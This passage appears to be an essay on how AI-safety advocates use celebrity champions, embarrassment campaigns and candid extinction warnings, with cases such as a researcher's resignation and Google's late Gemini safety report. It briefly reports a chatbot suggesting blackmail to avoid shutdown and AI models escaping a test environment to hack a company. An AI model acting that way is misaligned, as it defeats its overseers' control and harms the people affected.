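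The next wave came after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with scientists who signed it. Many had wanted the public's attention, and one, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, expected the letter to have an impact because of who else had signed. But a long list of experts can suggest more agreement than there is. The scientists interviewed disagreed about what the public should attend to. James Koppel worried most about existential risk, while others had immediate harms in mind.

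In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that ChatGPT was then five months old and most people were still astonished by it. There was no public backlash against AI for Hinton to build on, so he had to persuade people on the merits of his warning alone.

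### Opponents on the same list

In October 2025 advocates released a short statement saying that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports going ahead. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that more than a thousand public figures had signed, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* later put the total number of signatories at 50,000. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* noted that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not signed, nor had anyone notable from their companies.

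A list like this relies on surprise as well as fame. A conservative may ignore a warning from a member of the British royal family, and a liberal may ignore one from Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, but either may take notice when the two agree. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) follows the same approach. Its backers include the technology arm of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

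The members of such coalitions agree on less than the organisers believe. The declaration's priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and making AI companies accountable, and a trade union can endorse both out of concern for jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. A voter who follows one of these champions may hear almost nothing about extinction, even while hearing a lot about AI.

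### Recruiting creators

For about a decade, donors to AI safety mostly paid for work aimed at elite institutions. By April 2026 several groups were paying to reach the public through creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship that ended with an event in Berkeley, California. Its fellows were about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about books. They had to devote 60% of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

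ControlAI, a British campaign group, has drawn far more views by sponsoring videos on other YouTube channels than by posting on its own. All the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. View counts don't show whether viewers remembered the warning or believed it.

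How a message is packaged may also matter more than who delivers it. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz kept the same footage but replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to a detail deep in the research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

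A larger campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, followed later in 2026. Team Human asks people to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and says that creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers have joined. That total adds up each channel's subscribers, so a person who follows four of the channels is counted four times. The five largest channels, led by Mark Rober's with 83 million, account for more than half of the total. Signing doesn't commit a creator to making a video on the subject.

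The creators give different reasons for signing. The presenter of Joseph's Machines cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole, who makes videos about animals, wants to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. This variety may help the campaign, since each creator can speak sincerely to their own audience. Unlike most celebrity appeals, Team Human also gives fans something to do. They can sign a form that uses their postal code to send the signature to their representative, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

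### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The most widely seen warning so far came from Jacob Coxon, an almost unknown researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, although X counts views, and one person can account for several.

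Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and received far less attention.

| Researcher | Company and date of leaving | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 115 million by the next day |

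Coxon's sacrifice was real, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before they own any of their shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what competition would lead it to do. His post was therefore testimony about his colleagues' beliefs and fears, and it exposed no wrongdoing.

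Colleagues still at Anthropic soon confirmed Coxon's testimony. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced AI, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither gave up a job or shares to say so. Critics replied that such warnings are a form of advertising, a charge Coxon had already denied.

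Personal risk also matters when judging insiders who speak as a group. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore taking little risk, and the signature is weaker evidence of strong belief than a resignation would be.

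Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and a former UK Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

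Coxon was less eminent than Hinton, so his credentials don't explain the response. Lichtenberg thinks much of it was due to timing. US opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity prices. Fortune (2026) adds that the July hacking incident had given people a concrete example of AI out of control. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

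Lichtenberg's other explanation is a cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others visibly hold it. Suppose people see a post containing a warning, and each has a private hunch about whether the warning is sound, with a two-in-three chance of being right. The first two people think it is sound and share the post. The third thinks it is wrong, but she can infer that two hunches go against her one, so she reasonably shares it too. Everyone after her is in the same position. A million people may then endorse the post, though their endorsements reflect only the first two hunches.

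A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he is right. Cascades also make champions hard to plan for. If small accidents of timing decide which post takes off, an organisation that recruits ten credible insiders may get ten small audiences.

### What champions have achieved elsewhere

The best-known success comes from medicine. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie announced that she carried a BRCA1 gene mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, and that she had undergone a preventive double mastectomy. *The Angelina Jolie effect* collected figures from 12 family history clinics and 9 regional genetics services in the UK. Referrals in June and July 2013 were nearly two and a half times their level a year earlier, and about double from August to October. New national guidelines on familial breast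 cancer, published on 26 June, also attracted publicity, so Jolie's announcement doesn't account for the whole increase. *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Wisely and colleagues, 2015) found that preventive mastectomies among women at high risk also rose.

Jolie's story had advantages that a warning about AI lacks. A woman with a family history of breast cancer could see that the story applied to her, and she could immediately ask her doctor for a referral. Someone who learns from a celebrity that AI may kill everyone has no equivalent step to take.

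Leonardo DiCaprio's call for action on climate change in his Oscars speech in February 2016 is a closer comparison because the threat was global. Leas and colleagues (2016), in *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, found that Google searches for "climate change" rose by 261% that day and tweets on the subject by 636%. The increase in searches was about four times as large as on Earth Day, and searches stayed above their usual level for four more days. The study measured curiosity, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion or behaviour changed.

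Research on the "Greta Thunberg effect" comes closer to measuring mobilisation. Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,303 American adults and found that those more familiar with Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, were more willing to take part in collective action on global warming. They also believed more strongly that acting together would work, which may partly explain their willingness. But people who already care about the climate are more likely to know who Thunberg is. The link remained after the researchers accounted for each person's general support for climate activism, though a single survey can't establish whether the familiarity or the willingness came first.

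Brockington and Henson (2015), in *Signifying the public*, are more sceptical. Using surveys and focus groups in the UK, they found that most people recognised the big development charities, but about two-thirds couldn't connect any celebrity with any of the seven charities on a list. They argue that celebrity advocacy works mainly on elites. Politicians and executives meet the celebrity, assume the public is paying attention, and respond to public enthusiasm that may not exist. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when senators reacted to Coxon's view count before any poll could measure what voters thought of him.

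### Testing the messenger

These cases can't separate the effect of the champion's identity from the effects of the message, the timing and the publicity. An experiment can, by attributing the same text to different people. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read that AI is good or bad for the environment, and attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

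The warning lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The reassuring message raised them by 20 to 21 points with either messenger. Of the many attitudes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger made a detectable difference to only one, a preference for refrigerators with AI. With so many attitudes measured, that result could easily be chance.

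This suggests that what a message says matters more than whether an expert says it. But the experiment is a limited test of champions. Both messengers were anonymous professionals, and the topic was electricity use, so readers had no strong reason to doubt either. A claim that everyone may die sounds much less plausible, so listeners may need more reason to trust the speaker. The researchers also showed the text to every participant, whereas a celebrity's main job is to get people to look at it at all.

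Evidence on extinction warnings from famous people is much thinner. The post *Paper Summary* describes a study in which the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory tested news items, including a video of Musk and a CNN report on Hawking's warning. Each group of 50 Americans or Dutch people saw one item and answered questions before and after. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants afterwards ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time.

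One reader of the results attributed the CNN report's strong result to Hawking's reputation. Another replied that a CNBC article, mostly about Hawking, had done no better than average, and that most of the CNN report was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks well. The study's design makes it impossible to tell who was right, because the items differed in length, format and argument, there was no comparison group, and with 50 people a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

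### Attention that fades

A common objection to champions is that the attention they attract is brief. Interest in DiCaprio's subject returned to normal within a week. Coxon's post passed 115 million views in September, but when Gallup asked that month what the country's most important problem was, hardly anyone named technology. The post's reach evidently did not make the issue a priority for many people, at least not right away.

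Defenders can answer that a spike in attention is useful if there is something in place to act on it. Jolie's announcement had a lasting effect because clinics existed to receive the referrals. A petition could do the same for AI, as could legislation like that Sanders promised the day after Coxon's post. Repetition may also help, because each new champion reaches an audience that has already heard the idea. In 2026, news reports still routinely cited Hinton's 2023 warning.

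### Partisan, conflicted and paid champions

Champions can attract opposition as well as support. In YouGov's surveys, fear that AI will end humanity has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. Champions may have contributed to this divergence. Sanders is among the most visible politicians on the issue, and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's mood. But YouGov did not measure what caused the change, and the administration's support for the AI industry could explain it equally well. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to both sides had polarised the field, so policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

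Advocates reply that this is why they recruit Bannon alongside Prince Harry. But the gap between liberals and conservatives was wide in September 2026 despite nearly a year of such lists. It might have been wider without them, though there is no way to check.

Musk poses a different hazard as a champion because he builds the technology he warns about. Fourteen months after calling AI probably the biggest existential threat, he helped to found OpenAI, and in 2023 he started another AI company, xAI. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* reports that some people saw even his $10 million donation as a way of heading off public hostility to AI. Listeners may reasonably decide that he never meant his warnings. Advocates can respond as Sanders does, by treating the builders' fears as an admission, which is harder to dismiss than a critic's complaint when it comes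 from someone who profits from the technology. This response works best for people who stop building AI, as Hinton and Coxon did.

Payment has the opposite effect to Coxon's lost shares, because it gives the messenger a reason to speak other than belief. A fellow who must devote 60% of her videos to AI has to make them whether or not she is worried. Defenders note that sponsorship is common in online video, that viewers are used to it, and that the AI industry spends heavily on its own political campaigns. A sponsor can also work with someone who doesn't share its view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel without sponsorship. Fans who trust his judgement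 may therefore hear ControlAI's warning on one channel and his doubts about it on another.

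## Embarrassment: making neglect and broken promises look bad

Some advocates run embarrassment campaigns, which try to make people or institutions look foolish or dishonourable for ignoring a risk or breaking a promise. They do this because most people have to take a champion's warning about superintelligence on trust, but can check whether a company published a safety report it had promised. These advocates expect institutions to act once inaction becomes embarrassing, even if nobody in charge has changed their mind about the danger.

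Suppose a restaurant promises to display every hygiene inspection report in its window, and the local newspaper notices that the latest one is missing. The newspaper can appeal to a shared norm, because everyone agrees that restaurants should be clean and keep their word. Any passer-by can see the breach. The owner cares what customers think, since they can eat elsewhere, and can repair the breach by putting up the report. If any of these four conditions fails, the pressure on the owner weakens. A restaurant that serves only passing tourists can ignore the newspaper, and an owner who has no report to put up may attack the newspaper instead.

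Such a campaign can change the target's conduct, the public's opinion, or both. The owner might put up the report after one phone call, before most of the town has heard of the dispute, or might do nothing even though the whole town is furious. This matters for AI risk because a company that quietly fixes a breach has behaved better without drawing more public attention to the danger.

### Dung beetles and ice cream

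The oldest form of embarrassment in this field targets society as a whole. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* supported the point with a chart of paper counts from an academic database, which showed far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it.

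These comparisons may get around scope neglect, because everyone has a sense of how much ice cream matters. They are also short and funny, so people repeat them.

These comparisons meet the other conditions less well. A family that buys ice cream takes nothing away from safety research, and no single person set both budgets, so no particular person has done a wrong they could put right. Universities and research funders are a better target because they choose what to support. But a zoologist could reply that dung beetles matter to farming, and that a search for "human extinction" misses work on pandemics or nuclear war that lowers the risk without using the phrase.

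Research on existential risk has grown since 2013, but this is poor evidence that the comparisons worked, because AI has also advanced and sympathetic donors have spent heavily. No published study seems to have tested whether hearing either comparison changes what people believe, fund or do.

### Grading the companies

An F on a public scorecard embarrasses the company named, whatever the publisher intends. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of a safety index for AI companies since November 2024. Its president, Max Tegmark, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody," as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

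The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
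| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades, three received the same grade and only Meta received a higher one. The reviewers may have become stricter, or expected more of companies as their systems grew more powerful, so the lower grades don't show that grading makes companies behave worse. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the July hacking incident.

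The companies' retreat from earlier promises is more direct evidence of how they behave, and bad grades evidently did not embarrass them enough to prevent it. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary safety system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

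The scorecard gives companies a way to repair their reputations. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that each could make with fairly modest effort. OpenAI, for example, could stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisory group. Meta published a more detailed safety framework before its grade rose. But five companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the law may have influenced them more than the grades did.

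Companies can also question the graders. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and the panel includes Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for regulation. Each reviewer wrote a justification, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's average. A single overall grade can also hide a poor mark in one area. Anthropic can truthfully say it ranks first, although it got a D+ for existential safety.

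### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A specific broken promise is harder for a company to dismiss than a critic's grade, because the company chose the standard itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate". They also promised to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. No authority enforced these voluntary commitments.

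On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable AI models in the world, without a safety report. According to TIME, Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users when its head of product for Gemini told a technology website on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow the full launch.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the apparent breach on 9 April. Google published a short report a week later, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that the delay and the missing test results suggested Google hadn't finished testing the model before releasing it. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might now hold back its results until a model reached all users. On 28 April Google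 published a longer version of the report, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

The campaign group PauseAI UK turned this into a political issue. Its volunteers emailed their representatives, and on 29 August it published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's London-based AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when.

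The letter met all four conditions for embarrassment. People of every party think companies should keep their word, and the dates were on record. Google had reason to care about legislators who might regulate it, and it could easily repair the breach. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had chosen Google because DeepMind was nearby. DeepMind also had a better reputation for safety than Meta or xAI, so it had more to lose.

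Some people who work on AI safety doubted that Google had broken a promise, since the commitment to report publicly didn't specify when. They also worried that a release-day deadline would make companies rush their tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, is more careful than its title suggests. It says Google breached only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly violated the commitments by not disclosing whether governments had tested the model. The second charge is stronger, because journalists had asked Google directly and it hadn't answered.

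### What Google changed

Google denied any breach. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company was meeting its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But Google also gave TIME information it had withheld for months. It named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release. That admission was more damaging than the charge in the letter, which was mainly about secrecy.

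Google handled its next major model differently. In November 2025, Pichai announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the institute had received early access, and the post named the same three companies as independent assessors. The safety report came out the same month. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to "third party evaluator(s)" when describing tests for chemical and biological risks, and the blogger thezvi complained that readers could not verify who they were. Also, the outside testers had worked on an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one.

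Later reports varied in how much detail they gave. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google gave only a brief summary of its tests for severe risks, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the report on its latest flagship model, runs to more than 90 pages and includes an assessment of whether people could lose control of the system. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the model went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The letter's definition of deployment would not cover that kind of release.

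Google's general policy still leaves the company a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which is much weaker than a promise to name every tester.

It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the letter, because there is only one company and nothing to compare it with. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post by the group, points out that the institute received Gemini 3 before release only a couple of months after the letter, but doesn't claim that the letter caused this. Google also revised its safety framework in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced a closer partnership with the institute in December, so early access may already have been under discussion. The press had been criticising the company since April, which may also have contributed.

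The letter's effect on politicians is easier to trace. Several signatories spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK helped to arrange in December 2025, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment that the group had drafted. That was considerable influence for a group with only about 100 reliably active volunteers. No pollster appears to have asked whether the letter changed the public's view of Google or of AI.

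### Evidence from climate and human rights

The Paris climate agreement is the closest parallel to these voluntary promises. Tingley and Tomz point out in *What a Shame?* that governments set their own targets under the agreement, that it has no formal enforcement, and that many supporters hope naming and shaming will make up for that.

The political scientists Tingley and Tomz tested part of that hope in survey experiments with national samples of Americans. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* found that criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of honouring the agreement. Shaming worked better when the country had partly complied than when it had complied fully or not at all. Even then, the government could reduce the effect by defending itself skilfully.

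If the same pattern holds for AI, Google DeepMind was a well-chosen target because it had published something, though late and incompletely. A company that ignores safety altogether would be harder to shame. But the experiments measured what respondents thought of their own government, so they can't show whether that government would have cut its emissions. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on AI companies.

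Many people close to the climate negotiations also expect shaming to affect what governments do. In a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for climate conferences, 77% supported using naming and shaming and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*. These experts know the negotiators well, but their forecasts don't show whether shaming changed what governments did.

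Such records exist for human rights, and they are less encouraging. In a 2008 study of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton found that governments often strengthened political rights after public criticism but rarely reduced killings and torture. Some abuses became worse. A government can hold an election to satisfy its critics while its police go on torturing people. An AI company could publish longer safety reports, which are visible and take little effort, without slowing its work on superintelligence. The improvements in Google's reporting don't show whether its models became safer.

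### When shame provokes defiance

In her 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the response to shaming depends heavily on the relationship between critic and target. Governments have reasons to listen to a valued partner, but when a rival criticises them, leaders can win support at home by defying it. If she is right, an AI executive may lose little by rejecting criticism from a group that wants to shut down the executive's main project, and may gain standing with investors and with politicians who dislike regulation.

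Making an audience feel guilty carries a similar risk. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed the experiments on guilt in 2000 and found that more explicit appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less. In a 1995 study of advertisements aimed at working mothers, Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto found that the strongest guilt appeals mostly made the women angry with the advertiser. The ice cream comparison runs this risk if listeners feel accused by it. The risk is smaller for the letter to Google, because the public was asked to judge someone else.

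Campaigners who use embarrassment can reduce defiance by choosing critics the target can't easily dismiss. A former defence secretary, a bishop and members of rival parties signed the letter to Hassabis, which asked for changes Google could make without stopping its research. Protests and hunger strikes outside company offices also aim to embarrass, but usually demand much more. Praise may be a useful alternative. In a survey experiment about a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons, praise from other countries raised public support for joining, while shaming did not.

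Careless accusations make defiance easier and can damage the advocates' credibility. TIME's article on the letter said that xAI had yet to release a safety report for its Grok 4 model, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated nine days before the article appeared. If a tracker of company promises makes a mistake like this, the company can easily rebut the accusation, even if the report was late or thin.

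### The incentive to promise less

Publicising broken promises may discourage companies from making promises at all. Anthropic publishes one of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry, so critics can compare each new version with the last and object when it drops a pledge, whereas a company with no framework gives them nothing to compare. Companies can also narrow the promises they have already made. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan reported.

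Scorecards partly address this objection because they can lower a company's grade for promising nothing. Mistral has no full safety framework and came last in the index. But the penalty can be small. On safety frameworks, xAI got a D with a published framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- without one. A company that cares only about its grade gains little by writing down commitments that critics can later use against it.

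PauseAI UK wants to replace voluntary promises with law. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. On this view, a broken promise is useful even if the company never goes on to keep it, because it shows legislators that they can't rely on future promises. A legal duty would also apply to companies that had promised nothing.

### Whether the public shares the norm

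Embarrassment fails if the audience sees nothing wrong. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans tend to rank preventing extinction below more familiar problems. Someone who shares those priorities may find the ice cream comparison amusing without feeling that anyone has done wrong. The letter to Google relied instead on the belief, which almost everyone holds, that companies should keep their promises. It could therefore succeed with people who had never thought about extinction, but it may have taught them little about it, and they could conclude only that Google had missed a deadline.

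Advocates can reply that promises help to create norms. In survey experiments, *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) found much higher public support for controlling emissions in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the commitment was voluntary. Public pledges on safety might similarly lead people to expect more of AI companies. But the climate experiments concerned a promise by the respondents' own government on an issue they had heard about for decades, whereas few people are likely to know what Google signed in Seoul.

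## Saying plainly that everyone could die

A person could support every request in the parliamentarians' letter to Google without thinking about extinction. Some advocates think such indirect campaigns waste the public's attention. They want anyone who believes AI could kill everyone to say so plainly, because listeners who hear only a milder worry will reasonably conclude that the danger is mild.

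### The case for candour

The main organisation behind this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It wants the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI reported that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and to avoid risking its credibility on ideas that sounded strange. It rejected the advice, arguing that plenty of other organisations already took the diplomatic approach and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought that audiences had grown numb to political messaging and could tell when someone was manipulating them.

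MIRI's main reason for saying plainly that everyone could die was the size of its request. Legislators usually compromise, but MIRI believes that no compromise would prevent extinction. It therefore needs them to understand that, in its view, a superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings for speaking this way.

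Soares also argues that when a speaker brings up extinction with an embarrassed laugh, listeners learn that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. In his view, they are more likely to take it seriously from someone who mentions it the way an engineer would mention a crack in a dam. This fits the experiment in which calm companions kept people from reporting smoke.

Speakers may also underestimate their audience. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest suggestion he heard was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they worried superintelligence could wipe out humanity, in a process that might start within three years.

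A modest request can even look suspicious. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that, in Soares's description, more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to present it explicitly as protection against extinction and to give it real powers. One of them thought the bill failed because it was already slightly too controversial, and took the governor's veto as proof that Soares's advice was wrong. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians had treated the bill as red tape for a promising industry. He found their reaction understandable, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

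He asks advocates to be candid in what they say, but they can still say it courteously. An advocate can tell a senator that he needn't agree, explain the danger as she sees it, and offer to work with him on smaller matters in the meantime.

### How certain a candid speaker should sound

Yudkowsky and Soares follow their own advice. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge remotely like today's, every person on Earth will die. The page adds, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

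Many people who worry about AI don't believe anything that definite. A commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode*, a post about working at MIRI, thought it would be "vastly more credible" to say that humanity may well not survive and that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is. A critic of MIRI's 2024 strategy, who put the chance of extinction below 20%, objected that MIRI relies on analogies and makes few predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Stating the claim plainly doesn't answer that objection, because it adds no support for the claim.

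A candid message therefore depends on what the speaker believes. Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, would exaggerate if he said everyone will certainly die, and would conceal his view if he talked only about biased algorithms. His actual belief is frightening enough, since few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Soares argues that someone who puts the risk at 25% and someone who puts it at 90% can both tell a politician that the race to superintelligence is reckless, without settling their disagreement first. Some people nearer the lower figure reply that they can't honestly join a simple call to stop, because they think a badly designed halt could make matters worse.

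Soares's evidence that candour works comes mainly from the book's reception before publication. He and his colleagues asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities contacted without an introduction replied. The endorsements show that a blunt book did not put off every serious reader. They are weak evidence of how the public would react, because people willing to read a manuscript about extinction and endorse it publicly are unusual.

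In a fundraising appeal after the book's publication, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book valuably influenced their thinking, and that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the problem. It added that it "remains to be seen" how much of this will turn into action. AI systems also became more capable during those months, which may have made policymakers more receptive regardless of what MIRI said. MIRI also had an incentive to notice encouraging signs because it was asking for donations.

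### How fear leads to action or avoidance

Psychologists and communication researchers have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a widely used theory of when such messages work. In this model, a person makes two judgements in sequence.

Suppose a local council sends a homeowner a leaflet about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses and cause lung cancer. She first judges the threat by asking how bad lung cancer would be and how likely her house is to contain the gas. If either answer reassures her, she throws the leaflet away. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges her ability to respond by asking whether a fan under the floor would really remove the gas and whether she could afford one. If she answers yes to both, she tries to control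 the danger by ordering a test. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the council is exaggerating.

A warning that AI will kill everyone presents the most severe threat possible, but the proposed remedy is much harder to believe in. A voter has to think that governments could enforce a worldwide ban and that her own signature or phone call would help bring one about. According to Witte's theory, a voter who accepts the warning but doubts either point will avoid the subject or dismiss the messenger.

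The evidence that frightening messages persuade people is stronger than the evidence that they make people avoid the subject. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

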